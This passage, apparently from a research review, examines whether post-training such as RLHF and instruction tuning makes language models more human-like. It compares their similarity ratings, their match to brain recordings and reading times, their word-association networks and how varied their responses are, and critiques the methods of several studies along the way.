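GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 on some dimensions and hardly at all on others. The correlation with people's average ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for concreteness and from 0.90 to 0.93 for pleasantness, but stayed at 0.64 for excitement. Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that GPT-4 fell short on any of the seven general dimensions, on four of the six senses or on two of the five kinds of movement. GPT-3.5 reached this standard on four general dimensions, but on none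 of the senses or kinds of movement.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to images, which GPT-4 had in its training and GPT-3.5 did not. If images were responsible, the gains should be largest for dimensions closely related to sight. They used people's ratings to measure how closely each dimension was related to sight, and found values of 0.69 for how easily one can imagine a thing and 0.01 for taste. This measure accounted for 70 per cent of the variation across dimensions in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. For the improvement from Google's PaLM to its successor Gemini, which also learned from images, the figure was 26 per cent.

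This is better evidence than a single overall score, but other results in the paper fit less well with the idea that images helped GPT-4. In the comparison with individuals, the largest improvement was in taste. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 much about what things taste like. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may have helped GPT-4, but a model evidently doesn't need them to perform as well.

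The researchers doubt that RLHF affects their main findings, because the KL penalty keeps a model close to its earlier version. However, the penalty applies to the model's answers, not its concepts. They acknowledge that nobody can isolate RLHF's effect in models whose developers keep the training secret, and recommend studying smaller, open models instead.

### Why a newer model can't identify the cause

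GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been through RLHF, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding it. At most, GPT-4 had more human feedback or a different kind. It also had different pretraining data, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. If the two models perform differently, we can't tell how much each of these changes contributed. Testing more words or colours doesn't help, because the models still differ in the same ways.

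The method Xu and colleagues used for images could in principle test the effect of feedback. Researchers would have to predict which concepts human raters are likely to affect, then check whether the gains are larger for those concepts. That would be hard, because raters judge answers on every subject and there is no obvious equivalent of the contrast between sight and taste.

Newer assistants could become more human-like even if post-training makes each model less so. Suppose an older base model scores 0.50 for resemblance to people and post-training lowers this to 0.48. Its successor's base model scores 0.65, and post-training lowers that to 0.58. Anyone who can test only the two assistants will see an improvement from 0.48 to 0.58 and may attribute it to the newer model's training on human feedback, although post-training lowered that model's score by 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the older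 one. Binz and colleagues report a similar pattern in how closely models match people's behaviour in experiments. Base models have kept improving from one generation to the next, while the loss from post-training has grown.

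## Do brain recordings and reading times show a closer match?

Comparing models with brain recordings avoids a problem with similarity judgements, where a base model can score badly because it doesn't understand the task. A person who reads a story in a brain scanner doesn't have to answer questions, and neither does a model that processes the same story. Researchers can also use matched pairs of open models, which they can't do with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

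The results conflict. Two early studies found that post-training made models' internal vectors more like brain activity, while a later one found that larger models matched brain activity better but instruction tuning did not improve the match. Post-training has not consistently improved the match to reading times. Only a few of these comparisons separate RLHF from instruction tuning.

### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

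All three brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to infer which parts of the brain are active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across, and measures each one repeatedly while the person reads or listens.

One method uses regression to predict these measurements from a model's vectors. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, applied it to recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, which appeared on a screen at two words per second. The scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image covers four words. The researchers ran the same chapter through a model, recorded its vector for each word, compressed each vector to ten numbers and averaged these over the words in each image. Blood flow peaks about six seconds after the brain responds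 to a word, so they predicted each image from the numbers for the previous four, 40 in all:

predicted activity in a voxel = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

The x's are the model's numbers, and the w's are weights that the regression fits for each voxel. Aw and colleagues fitted the weights on three quarters of the recordings, predicted the remaining quarter, and correlated the predictions with the actual recordings. They repeated this for every layer and used the best layer's correlation as the model's score.

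The other method is RSA, which here correlates the differences in brain activity between sentences with the differences between a model's vectors for those sentences.

The two methods can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a model's vector for each word has only two numbers, one for whether the thing is an animal and one for ten times the number of letters in the word:

| Word | Animal | Letters × 10 |
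|---|---|---|
| lizard | 1 | 60 |
| snake | 1 | 50 |
| hammer | 0 | 60 |
| saw | 0 | 30 |

A regression could perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to animals by giving the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. RSA uses the unweighted distances, which place "lizard" 1 unit from "hammer" but 10 units from "snake". RSA is the better test of knowledge structure because it tests whether the model arranges things as the brain does, while regression tests whether the model's vectors contain the information needed to predict brain activity. However, a model can still score well on RSA by matching the brain on broad groups alone.

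Neither brain recordings nor reading times isolate concepts when people read continuous text. Brain activity during a story also depends on grammar, the topic and how hard the reader is concentrating, and each brain image combines responses to several words. If tuning raises a model's score, the model may have become better at following the plot without representing lizards as any more similar to snakes.

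### Early signs of a gain

Aw and colleagues tested 25 models from the T5 and LLaMA families, 17 of them instruction-tuned. They used the *Harry Potter* recordings, as well as scans of people reading separate sentences and of people listening to stories. Instruction tuning raised the average score across the three datasets by 6.2 per cent, and 13 of the 17 tuned models scored higher than their base models.

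The gain came mostly from T5, which learned to fill gaps in text rather than to predict the next word. Aw and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models but left them out of the headline figure, because they performed close to chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the average changes by family, calculated from the full results:

| Family | Tuned models | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
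| T5 | 12 | +7.5% |
| LLaMA | 5 | +2% |
| GPT-2 | 4 | −2% |

All four GPT-2 models scored slightly lower after tuning. Aw and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to learn much from a fairly small set of instructions. They may be right, but size alone can't be the reason, because even smaller T5 models improved after much more extensive tuning.

The LLaMA models may have had little room to improve. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how consistent the recordings are. The average ceiling here was 0.224, and the base LLaMA models already scored 0.226, 0.220 and 0.227. Two of these scores are above the ceiling, so the estimate must be too low. That makes it hard to know how much a further gain of 0.005 means.

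Aw and colleagues point out that the tuned Vicuna-13B (0.229) beat the base LLaMA-33B (0.227), which is more than twice its size. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the untuned LLaMA-7B scored almost the same as LLaMA-33B. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size (correlation 0.95), but that trend comes mainly from the difference between the small T5 models and all the larger models.

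Aw and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered by tuning one copy of LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset and another on the same examples with the instructions removed. One example contains an instruction to write a short paragraph about a given topic, the topic "the importance of renewable energy", and the paragraph itself. The second copy was trained on only the topic and the paragraph. Both copies got better at predicting brain activity during training, but the copy trained with the instructions improved more. Some of the gain therefore came from training on more text. The rest may have come from learning to follow instructions, though the copy trained without them also had less text to learn from.

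Only one of the 17 tuned models, StableVicuna-13B, allows a test of RLHF. It is Vicuna-13B with RLHF added, and it scored 0.225, compared with 0.229 for Vicuna-13B and 0.220 for the original base model. RLHF undid almost half of the gain from instruction tuning, but a difference of 0.004 between two models could easily be noise.

In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a more consistent effect using RSA. They compared nine base models and 14 post-trained ones with brain recordings of five people reading 627 sentences and 180 single words. Aw and colleagues had used the same sentence recordings, but only from brain areas that respond to language, whereas Ren and colleagues picked 1,000 voxels at random for each person. For each sentence, they averaged the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens.

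Thirteen of the 14 post-trained models scored higher than their base models when the researchers used the last layer, and all 14 did when they used the middle layer. The average gain in the last layer was 0.017, on base scores of between 0.20 and 0.28. The standard deviation of each score was about 0.015, nearly as large as the gain. The gain could still be real, because every model was compared with brain recordings from the same five people, but Ren and colleagues report no test of whether each person's scores rose.

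They also conclude that post-training matters more than size, because Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.269 and the Llama 2 70B base model scored 0.257. Their other results don't support this. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama 2 base score by 0.036, whereas post-training raised the score by 0.025 on average across the three sizes. For Llama 3, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 0.024 and post-training added 0.016. In the middle layer, the 13B chat model and the 70B base model scored about the same, at 0.277 to 0.278.

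Two series of models show what preference training adds after instruction tuning. DPO raised the score from 0.226 to 0.230 for a model based on Amber, and from 0.257 to 0.267 for Zephyr, which is based on Mistral 7B. Both gains are small, and Zephyr learned from another language model's preferences rather than people's. Llama 2 Chat learned from human raters, but its developers released no version from just before RLHF, so its gain of between 0.019 and 0.035 includes the effect of instruction tuning.

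Ren and colleagues used 20 of the 180 single words in these recordings, ten positive, such as "laugh" and "kindness", and ten negative, such as "prison" and "pain". Post-training raised the similarity between models and brains for both groups. But 20 words chosen for their emotional tone can't show whether the wider pattern of concepts became more human-like. The full set of 180 could have supported a test of how the brain relates individual concepts.

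### A study that found no effect of tuning

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's eye movements and brain activity. About 50 native English speakers read five science articles in a scanner, one sentence at a time, while a camera tracked their eyes. Readers look back at earlier words and skip others. For example, one participant read "Could humans live on Mars some day" by looking at "humans" twice, then "Could", then "humans" again, then "on", "Mars" and "on", and never looked directly at "live".

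Gao and colleagues used these backward jumps to study how readers connect words. For each sentence, they counted how often each person's eyes jumped from a word back to each earlier one. They compared these counts with the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, each with its own weights. The researchers used regression to predict the jump counts from the weights of all the heads in a layer. For the brain data, they added up each voxel's activity at the moments when the eyes jumped between two words, and predicted that total from the attention weights too.

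Larger models predicted both the jumps and the brain activity better. For the brain data, the table gives the difference between two models as Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation.

| Models compared | Left side of the brain | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and GPT-2 774M | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA 13B and 7B | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA 30B and 13B | 2.2 | none found |
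| LLaMA 65B and 30B | 7.1 | 3.7 |

These effect sizes are far above 0.8, which psychologists usually call large, but they are inflated because Gao and colleagues calculated them only for brain areas they had selected for showing a difference between the models. The differences in correlation on their brain maps are at most 0.025, and the difference between LLaMA 30B and 13B narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

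At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, there was no detectable difference between LLaMA and its tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, in how well they predicted readers' eye movements and brain activity. The tuned models also didn't match participants any better in the later articles, even though participants answered comprehension questions after every article and so might have started to read more like someone carrying out instructions.

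The journal published the referees' objections and the replies in a *Peer Review File* (2025). The most serious objection was that the brain analysis favored larger models. The first version fitted the regression and scored it on the same data, and a regression with more predictors will always fit such data at least as well. GPT-2 774M has 20 attention heads per layer and LLaMA 65B has 64, so the larger model had an automatic advantage. One referee, Samuel Nastase, demonstrated the problem with random numbers. Gao and colleagues first defended their method, then redid the analysis by testing the regression on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Larger models still did better, and Nastase wrote that he found the results much more convincing. The objection never applied to the result for tuning, because a tuned model has the same number of heads as its base.

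Another referee wanted more tuned models, so Gao and colleagues added instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral. They compared these with LLaMA 7B, which is neither model's base, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of tuning. They also added a more useful second set of scans, from people listening to 20 minutes of *The Little Prince* in Chinese. With these scans, they compared the base versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B with the post-trained versions, which had gone through preference training as well as instruction tuning. Again, the larger models matched the scans better, but post-training didn't improve the match.

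The listeners also answered multiple-choice questions about the story, and Gao and colleagues tried to predict their brain activity from the probability each model gave to the right answer. The base version gave better predictions at 8 billion parameters (0.219 against 0.211), but the post-trained version gave better ones at 70 billion (0.259 against 0.243). If post-training generally made models more like people answering questions, it should have improved the predictions at both sizes.

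### Why the brain studies disagree

The choice of models can't be the main reason, because the studies share several matched pairs:

| Base and tuned model | Aw and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B | 0.226 → 0.223 | 0.210 → 0.222 | no difference |
| LLaMA-13B, Vicuna-13B | 0.220 → 0.229 | 0.222 → 0.243 | no difference |
| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-7B | 0.226 → 0.235 | not tested | no difference |
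| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | not tested | 0.254 → 0.270 | no difference |
| Llama 3 70B, Instruct | not tested | 0.278 → 0.294 | no difference |

A more likely reason is that Gao and colleagues measured attention weights, while the other two studies measured vectors. Attention weights determine which earlier words a model draws on, but not what it takes from them. When Gao and colleagues compared the attention weights of base and tuned LLaMA models directly, they found little difference in most pairs, with Vicuna 13B the main exception. If tuning barely changes the weights, a test based on them can't show much of an effect, even if the vectors have changed.

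Nastase asked whether Gao and colleagues had tried using the vectors. They replied that this wouldn't work for reading, because readers' eyes jump around and a model can't properly process words in that order. The listeners heard every word of *The Little Prince* in order, but Gao and colleagues used attention weights for them too, to keep the two analyses comparable. Repeating the listening comparison with vectors would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

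The tuned models did distribute their attention over a sentence differently when Gao and colleagues put "Please translate this sentence into German:" before it. The base models' attention hardly changed, and random words in place of the instruction had no such effect on the tuned models. Ren and colleagues similarly found that adding "Please complete the following text:" raised similarity to the brain more in post-trained models than in base models. The effect of tuning may therefore depend on whether the model processes the text as an instruction to follow or as ordinary text to read.

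Another possible explanation is that the effect is small. In the study by Aw and colleagues, tuning raised the LLaMA scores by only about 2 per cent. Gao and colleagues used 148 sentences and only the brain activity from moments when readers looked back, so they could have missed a difference that small.

Results can differ even when studies use the same method. Aw and colleagues also tried RSA on Llama 2, and the tuned versions scored slightly lower than the base versions, at 0.63 against 0.65 for the 7B model and 0.65 against 0.68 for the 13B model. Ren and colleagues found that the tuned versions scored higher at both sizes. The two teams chose different voxels, and perhaps different layers, and those choices evidently affected the scores as much as the tuning did.

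The vectors of tuned models may contain slightly more of the information that predicts brain activity, but there is weaker evidence that tuning arranges this information more like the brain does.

### How surprisal predicts reading time

People read expected words faster than unexpected ones. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers convert it to surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

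Suppose a model is given "The gardener watered the" and assigns "roses" a probability of 1/8 and "piano" 1/1,024. The surprisal is 3 bits for "roses" and 10 bits for "piano". If people slow down much more at "piano" than at "roses", the model's predictions resemble their expectations.

Long words and rare words also take longer to read, so researchers have to separate the effects of length and frequency from that of surprisal. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) predicted each word's reading time from its length and frequency, and from the length, frequency and surprisal of the two words before it. They then added the word's own surprisal and scored each language model by how much its surprisal values improved the prediction.

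Surprisal depends partly on knowledge of the world, such as what gardeners usually water. It also depends on grammar, common phrases and the style of the text, so a better score isn't direct evidence of more human-like concepts. The measure does test the model's predictions without asking the model a question.

### Do tuned models predict reading better?

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 26 models on two collections of reading times. The Dundee Corpus comes from eye tracking, while for the Natural Stories Corpus people pressed a button to reveal each word. These are the scores for the open models that they tested with and without tuning:

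| Model | Dundee, base → tuned | Natural Stories, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

The tuned version did better in eight of these ten comparisons. This is surprising because Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that tuned models are often worse than base models at simulating how people read. Part of their evidence is that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored lower than the base model davinci-002 on both collections. But neither model was tuned from davinci-002, so these aren't matched pairs.

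Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is more useful because the later model apparently added only RLHF. RLHF had no consistent effect on how well surprisal predicted reading times. The score fell from 9.35 to 8.91 on the Dundee Corpus and rose from 5.30 to 5.83 on Natural Stories.

The results for entropy support Kuribayashi and colleagues' conclusion better. Entropy is the average surprisal of the next word, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns before the word appears. It is 2 bits if the model divides the probability equally among four words, and close to 0 if one word gets nearly all of it. The researchers used two versions of this measure. Across both, tuning the open models made the predictions of reading time worse in 13 of 20 comparisons. With the standard version, the predictions got worse in all six comparisons for Llama 2 but improved in three of the four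 for Falcon.

Llama 2's chat models had RLHF, while Falcon's developers used only supervised tuning, so Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be especially harmful. They note that the two families also differ in design and training data. Their suggestion is consistent with preference training's tendency to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. A model that puts too much probability on a few next words would poorly predict where readers feel uncertain, even if it ranks the likely words sensibly.

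Their other argument starts from the odd finding that the better a base model predicts text, the worse it predicts reading times. The smallest GPT-2 scored 15.61 on Natural Stories and Llama 2 70B only 4.51, probably because large models can predict words that still surprise people. Tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so if this pattern held, tuning should make them clearly better at predicting reading times. In 32 of 34 cases, though, the tuned model scored lower than the pattern implies for a base model equally bad at predicting text.

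This shows that tuning doesn't make a model's errors more human the way a smaller size does. But it isn't evidence that tuned models are worse than their base models, since several improved on their base models and still counted as failures by this standard.

The researchers also tried prompting the tuned models to read more like people. In one prompt, they told the models that people make careless grammatical errors and are worse than language models at guessing the next word. In others, they asked for simple grammar or difficult vocabulary. It helped to use prompts based on the theory that readers often settle for a rough, "good-enough" understanding of a sentence, but the tuned models still did worse than small base models. Asking the models directly how hard each word would be to read worked worse than using their word probabilities, as Hu and Levy found with grammar.

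Aw and colleagues had reached a similar result using 179 people's reading times from the Natural Stories dataset. They correlated how improbable a word was under each model with how long people took to read it, without controlling for word frequency. Nine of the 17 tuned models scored higher than their base models, seven scored lower and one was unchanged. The LLaMA models hardly changed. Their largest gain was 0.012, for StableVicuna, the only one trained with RLHF. Some T5 models scored much lower, with T5-base falling from 0.333 to 0.152 after Google's FLAN tuning. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, so its next-word probabilities may not be a fair test of what it has learned to predict.

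Aw and colleagues found that tuning improved the match with brain activity but not with reading times, even though some of the scans and all the reading times came from the same collection of stories. These results are compatible because the brain scores use a model's internal vectors, while the reading scores use the probabilities it finally gives to words. Post-training rewards a model for writing good answers, which can distort the probabilities it gives to a story's next words without removing information about the story from its vectors. The two measures differ even more sharply in how they change with model size. Gao and colleagues found that larger models predicted brain activity and backward eye movements better, but Kuribayashi and colleagues found that larger base models generally predicted reading times worse.

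## Do assistant models associate words, and differ from one another, as people do?

Reading times and brain recordings reflect both what people know about a subject, such as lizards, and how hard a sentence is to follow. Word association is a simpler measure. A person sees "dog" and writes the first word that comes to mind, perhaps "cat" or "bone". With enough cue words and people, researchers can map which concepts bring others to mind.

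Assistant models usually give sensible associations, and often the ones people give most. But a model asked a hundred times tends to give far fewer different answers than a hundred people do. Some researchers suspect that RLHF causes this, but most of them tested only finished assistants. One study compared models with and without preference training and found less variety in the models with it, though nearly all of those had learned from the preferences of other language models.

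### From lists of words to networks

Researchers turn free associations into a network by linking each cue to people's responses. If 20 of 100 people respond to "dog" with "cat", the link between the two words gets a weight of 20.

In fluency tasks, people get a minute or more to name as many things of one kind as they can, such as animals, without any cues. Researchers then look at which names tend to occur in the same people's lists. Suppose 20 people name a lion, 20 name a tiger and 15 name both. The cosine similarity of the two words is 15 ÷ √(20 × 20), or 0.75. Researchers calculate this for every pair and keep only the strongest links. Some studies instead link words that follow each other in a list.

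The clustering coefficient measures how often a word's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Path length is the smallest number of links between two words, averaged over all pairs. Modularity measures how far the network splits into separate groups:

modularity = share of links inside groups − share expected by chance

Here are two invented networks of six animals. In the first, lion, tiger and leopard are all linked to one another, as are cow, pig and horse. Lion is also linked to cow and horse. In the second, the animals form a chain: lion, tiger, leopard, cow, pig, horse.

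| | Two connected groups | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.78 | 0 |
| Average path length | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Modularity | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The first network has six of its eight links inside the two groups, and half would be expected there by chance, so its modularity is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The chain has four of its five links inside the same groups, so its modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Getting from lion to horse takes one step in the first network and five in the chain.

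A model would produce this chain if it listed the animals in the same order every time and researchers linked neighbouring words. The resulting word network would look stretched and fragmented even if the model accurately represented how lions relate to cows.

### Fragmented networks, with exceptions

*The fluency-based semantic network of LLMs differs from humans* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared lists of animals from 30 people with lists from several language models. Each model was asked to play people in 30 common occupations, such as a chef, to make its lists more varied. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026), the models' semantic networks had longer paths, less clustering and higher modularity than people's. More creative people tend to have the opposite pattern, so Wang and colleagues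 concluded that the models were less creative and flexible than people, although they hadn't measured creativity.

Domanti and colleagues gave 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with GPT-4o two fluency tasks, two free-association tasks and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a shoe and a fork. GPT-4o's network again had longer paths, at 4.38 links compared with 3.43 for the less creative half of the students and 3.33 for the more creative half. The difference in clustering was tiny (0.705 against 0.710 and 0.715). It was statistically significant, but almost any difference would be, because the researchers recalculated each network 1,000 times from random halves of the data. GPT-4o's ideas were more original than those of the less creative students, even though its network was supposedly more rigid. The shape of a model's network may therefore be a poor guide to the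 ideas it can produce.

Comparisons like these also depend on which people the researchers choose. Cınar, Robinson and Gedik (2026), in *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?*, used lists from 20 literate adults in Ankara and 24 others who were taking literacy courses. GPT-5 did the same tasks aloud in ChatGPT's voice mode, with the same one-minute limit, while playing each of the literate participants. These are the results for fruits:

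| | Learning to read | Literate | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per list | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Path length | 2.84 | 3.51 | 4.52 |
| Clustering | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Cınar and colleagues conclude that literacy makes semantic memory more efficient, while learning only from text produces a fragmented, "hyper-literate" network. However, path length rises in the same order as the number of words, and larger networks usually have longer paths, so GPT-5's path length may simply reflect how many words it produced. On clustering, the literate adults were far closer to GPT-5 than to the adults learning to read, so a model can differ less from one group of people than that group differs from another.

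*Lexical organization in humans and large language models*, by contrast, found that native speakers of Spanish and advanced learners had very similar networks, while ChatGPT 5.2 had longer paths and higher modularity than both.

Two larger studies fit the pattern less well. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) asked for words beginning with F and found shorter paths in the model's network than in people's. *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used free association with 12,281 cues and found more clustering in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct than in people.

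| Study | Task | Clustering in models | Path length | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Animals | lower | longer | higher |
| Domanti and colleagues | Fluency and free association | slightly lower | longer | higher |
| Cınar and colleagues | Animals, fruits, household objects | lower | longer | higher |
| Qiu and colleagues | Words beginning with F | lower | shorter | not given |
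| Xiao and colleagues | Free association | higher | not given | not given |

The tasks and the methods of building networks differ enough to explain some of this. Low variety in a model's responses could also change its network, even if its concepts were no different. If nearly every list from a model contains "lion", "elephant" and "dog", all three pairs have a cosine similarity close to 1, and choosing the strongest links becomes almost arbitrary. In free association, a model that uses few different words will keep linking the same ones, which could raise clustering. It therefore makes sense to look at variety directly.

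### Twelve thousand cues

The largest public collection of English word associations is the Small World of Words, with responses from tens of thousands of people. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave its cues to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They repeated each cue 100 times and asked for three associations each time, which produced more than three million responses per model. They built one network from each model's responses and one from the human responses, leaving out words missing from a standard dictionary database and links that came up only once.

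| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 105,367 | 41,369 | 15,275 |
| Human links the model lacks | – | 70% | 69% | 84% |
| Model's links that people lack | – | 81% | 51% | 24% |

Llama gave almost as many different responses as people did, but people hadn't made most of its links. Some of the models' variety clearly came from junk responses. Mistral often responded with "input" or "output", which are words about the task itself, and a dictionary check can't catch them because they are real words. Unlike Llama, Haiku lacked most of the human links, but three quarters of the links it did make were human ones.

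Abramski and colleagues then tested whether the networks could predict how quickly people recognise words. In simulations, they activated one word, such as "doctor", let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much reached a target such as "nurse". Across 100 word pairs, the human network's activations correlated at −0.63 with people's reaction times, and the models' at between −0.61 and −0.66. Haiku's network predicted reaction times best, though with so few pairs its lead could easily be chance. Haiku gave only about an eighth as many different responses as people, but this didn't noticeably harm its predictions.

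### Steps from animal to animal

A network combines many lists, so it doesn't show the order in which each person thought of things. When people list animals, they often name a few from one group, such as pets, run out, and jump to another, such as sea creatures. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied these jumps in lists from 82 people and from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

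They tested each model at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. At 0, a model picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. They had the models role-play the same 30 occupations that Wang and colleagues had used, and matched the length of the models' lists to that of people's lists.

An OpenAI embedding model turned the words into vectors, and the researchers calculated three measures from them:

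- **Step size** is how far the vector for the list so far moves when the next animal is added. Going from "dog" to "shark" is a bigger step than going from "cat" to "dog".
- **Entropy** describes how unpredictable the mix of large and small steps is.
- **Dispersion** is how far the animals lie, on average, from the centre of the list.

People scored higher than all three models on every measure, meaning they took larger and less predictable steps and covered more ground. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the models to take larger steps because earlier work had found that models' networks were more spread out.

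The entropy result is the hardest to interpret. The researchers counted a step as large if it was above the median for its own list. About half the steps in every list are therefore large, so the entropy of the two categories should be nearly the same for everyone. The differences in entropy must come from some other detail of the calculation, possibly the correction for list length.

Changing the temperature brought some individual measures closer to people's. Claude was close to people on step size and entropy at 0.75 and 0.9, but on dispersion only at 0.6. GPT-4o's lists were narrower than people's at every temperature. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting reproduced the whole human profile. Gemini at 0.6 may be an exception. Its step size and dispersion were indistinguishable from people's, and its entropy may have matched too, because they list 0.6 among the settings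 where Gemini or GPT-4o matched people on entropy. The matches also followed no clear pattern as the temperature rose. Gemini's step size matched people's at 0, 0.15, 0.6, 0.75 and 1, but not at 0.3, 0.45 or 0.9. With about 30 lists per setting, some of these matches and mismatches are probably due to chance.

The researchers suggest that RLHF may have contributed to the differences, because developers use it to make good assistants, not to imitate human memory. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so their study can't show what effect human feedback had. The base models might have produced lists just as narrow.

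### Newer models, fewer words

In the study by Qiu and colleagues, 106 people had one minute to say words beginning with F. The task measures variety well, because thousands of answers are acceptable and there is no reason to prefer one. It has little to do with how knowledge is structured, since the most common answers ("fun", "fire" and "fan") have only their first letter in common.

The researchers tested 34 models in 45 configurations, some with reasoning switched on or set to different levels. They ran each configuration 106 times, each time giving the model one participant's age, education and number of correct answers. They analysed the 21 configurations that kept closely to the requested number of words. The table gives some of the results, each based on nearly 1,800 answers.

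| | Different words | Words from only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 137 | 43 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 77 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 148 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 139 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 20 |
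| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

Even the most varied model produced fewer than half as many different words as people did. Newer models were often less varied than older ones, most clearly at Anthropic, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more varied than all of its successors in the analysis. Variety did not decline at OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 gave about as many different words as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

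Reasoning had mixed effects too. Thinking reduced variety in all three Claude models tested with and without it, though in Claude 4 Sonnet only from 74 words to 73. In GPT-5.2, more reasoning increased variety. These comparisons isolate the effect of one change better than comparisons between generations do, because only the reasoning setting differs. They also show that a model can give much less varied answers without any change to what it has stored.

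The researchers tested whether a group of different models would vary as a group of people does. They replaced each participant with a model drawn at random from the 33 configurations that had roughly followed the length instructions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed groups produced 179 different words on average, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did alone.

The reason is that the models mostly use the same words. When two models were compared, an average of 74 per cent of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, and among Anthropic's models the figure was 90 per cent. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to similar training text and similar designs. Post-training could also contribute, especially since developers often train on answers from other companies' models, but comparing assistants with each other can't separate these causes.

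### With and without preference training

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. The two models in a pair shared the same base model, but only one had preference training. In four pairs, both models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of preference training rather than of learning to answer questions.

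The researchers wanted to measure differences between people, which is harder than measuring differences between answers. Suppose half the answers to "What colour is jealousy?" are green and half are red. The population may contain two groups with different, stable ideas of jealousy, or everyone may be torn between the two colours and pick one at random. Telling these cases apart requires asking each person twice.

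In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen one of 88 colours for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Murthy and colleagues asked each model for colour codes instead, twice per word, and simulated 150 participants. They measured how different two colours look using the LAB formula, and scored each word like this:

diversity = average over participants of |internal distance − population distance| ÷ √2

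The internal distance is the difference between a participant's own two answers. The population distance is the average difference between the answers of different participants. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, the internal distance is small and the population distance is large, so the score is high. The average score for people was 15.82, and no model reached it.

The printed formula can score random answers as if they were lasting differences between people. Suppose green and red are 100 units apart. If half the people always say green and half always say red, every internal distance is 0, the population distance is about 50, and the score is 50 ÷ √2, or about 35. If everyone instead picks at random each time, half the internal distances will be 0 and half will be 100, which average 50, the same as the population distance. Nobody differs from anyone else in a lasting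 way, so the score should be 0. But the formula takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging, and both |0 − 50| and |100 − 50| equal 50, so the score is again about 35. The formula does correctly give 0 when everyone always says green.

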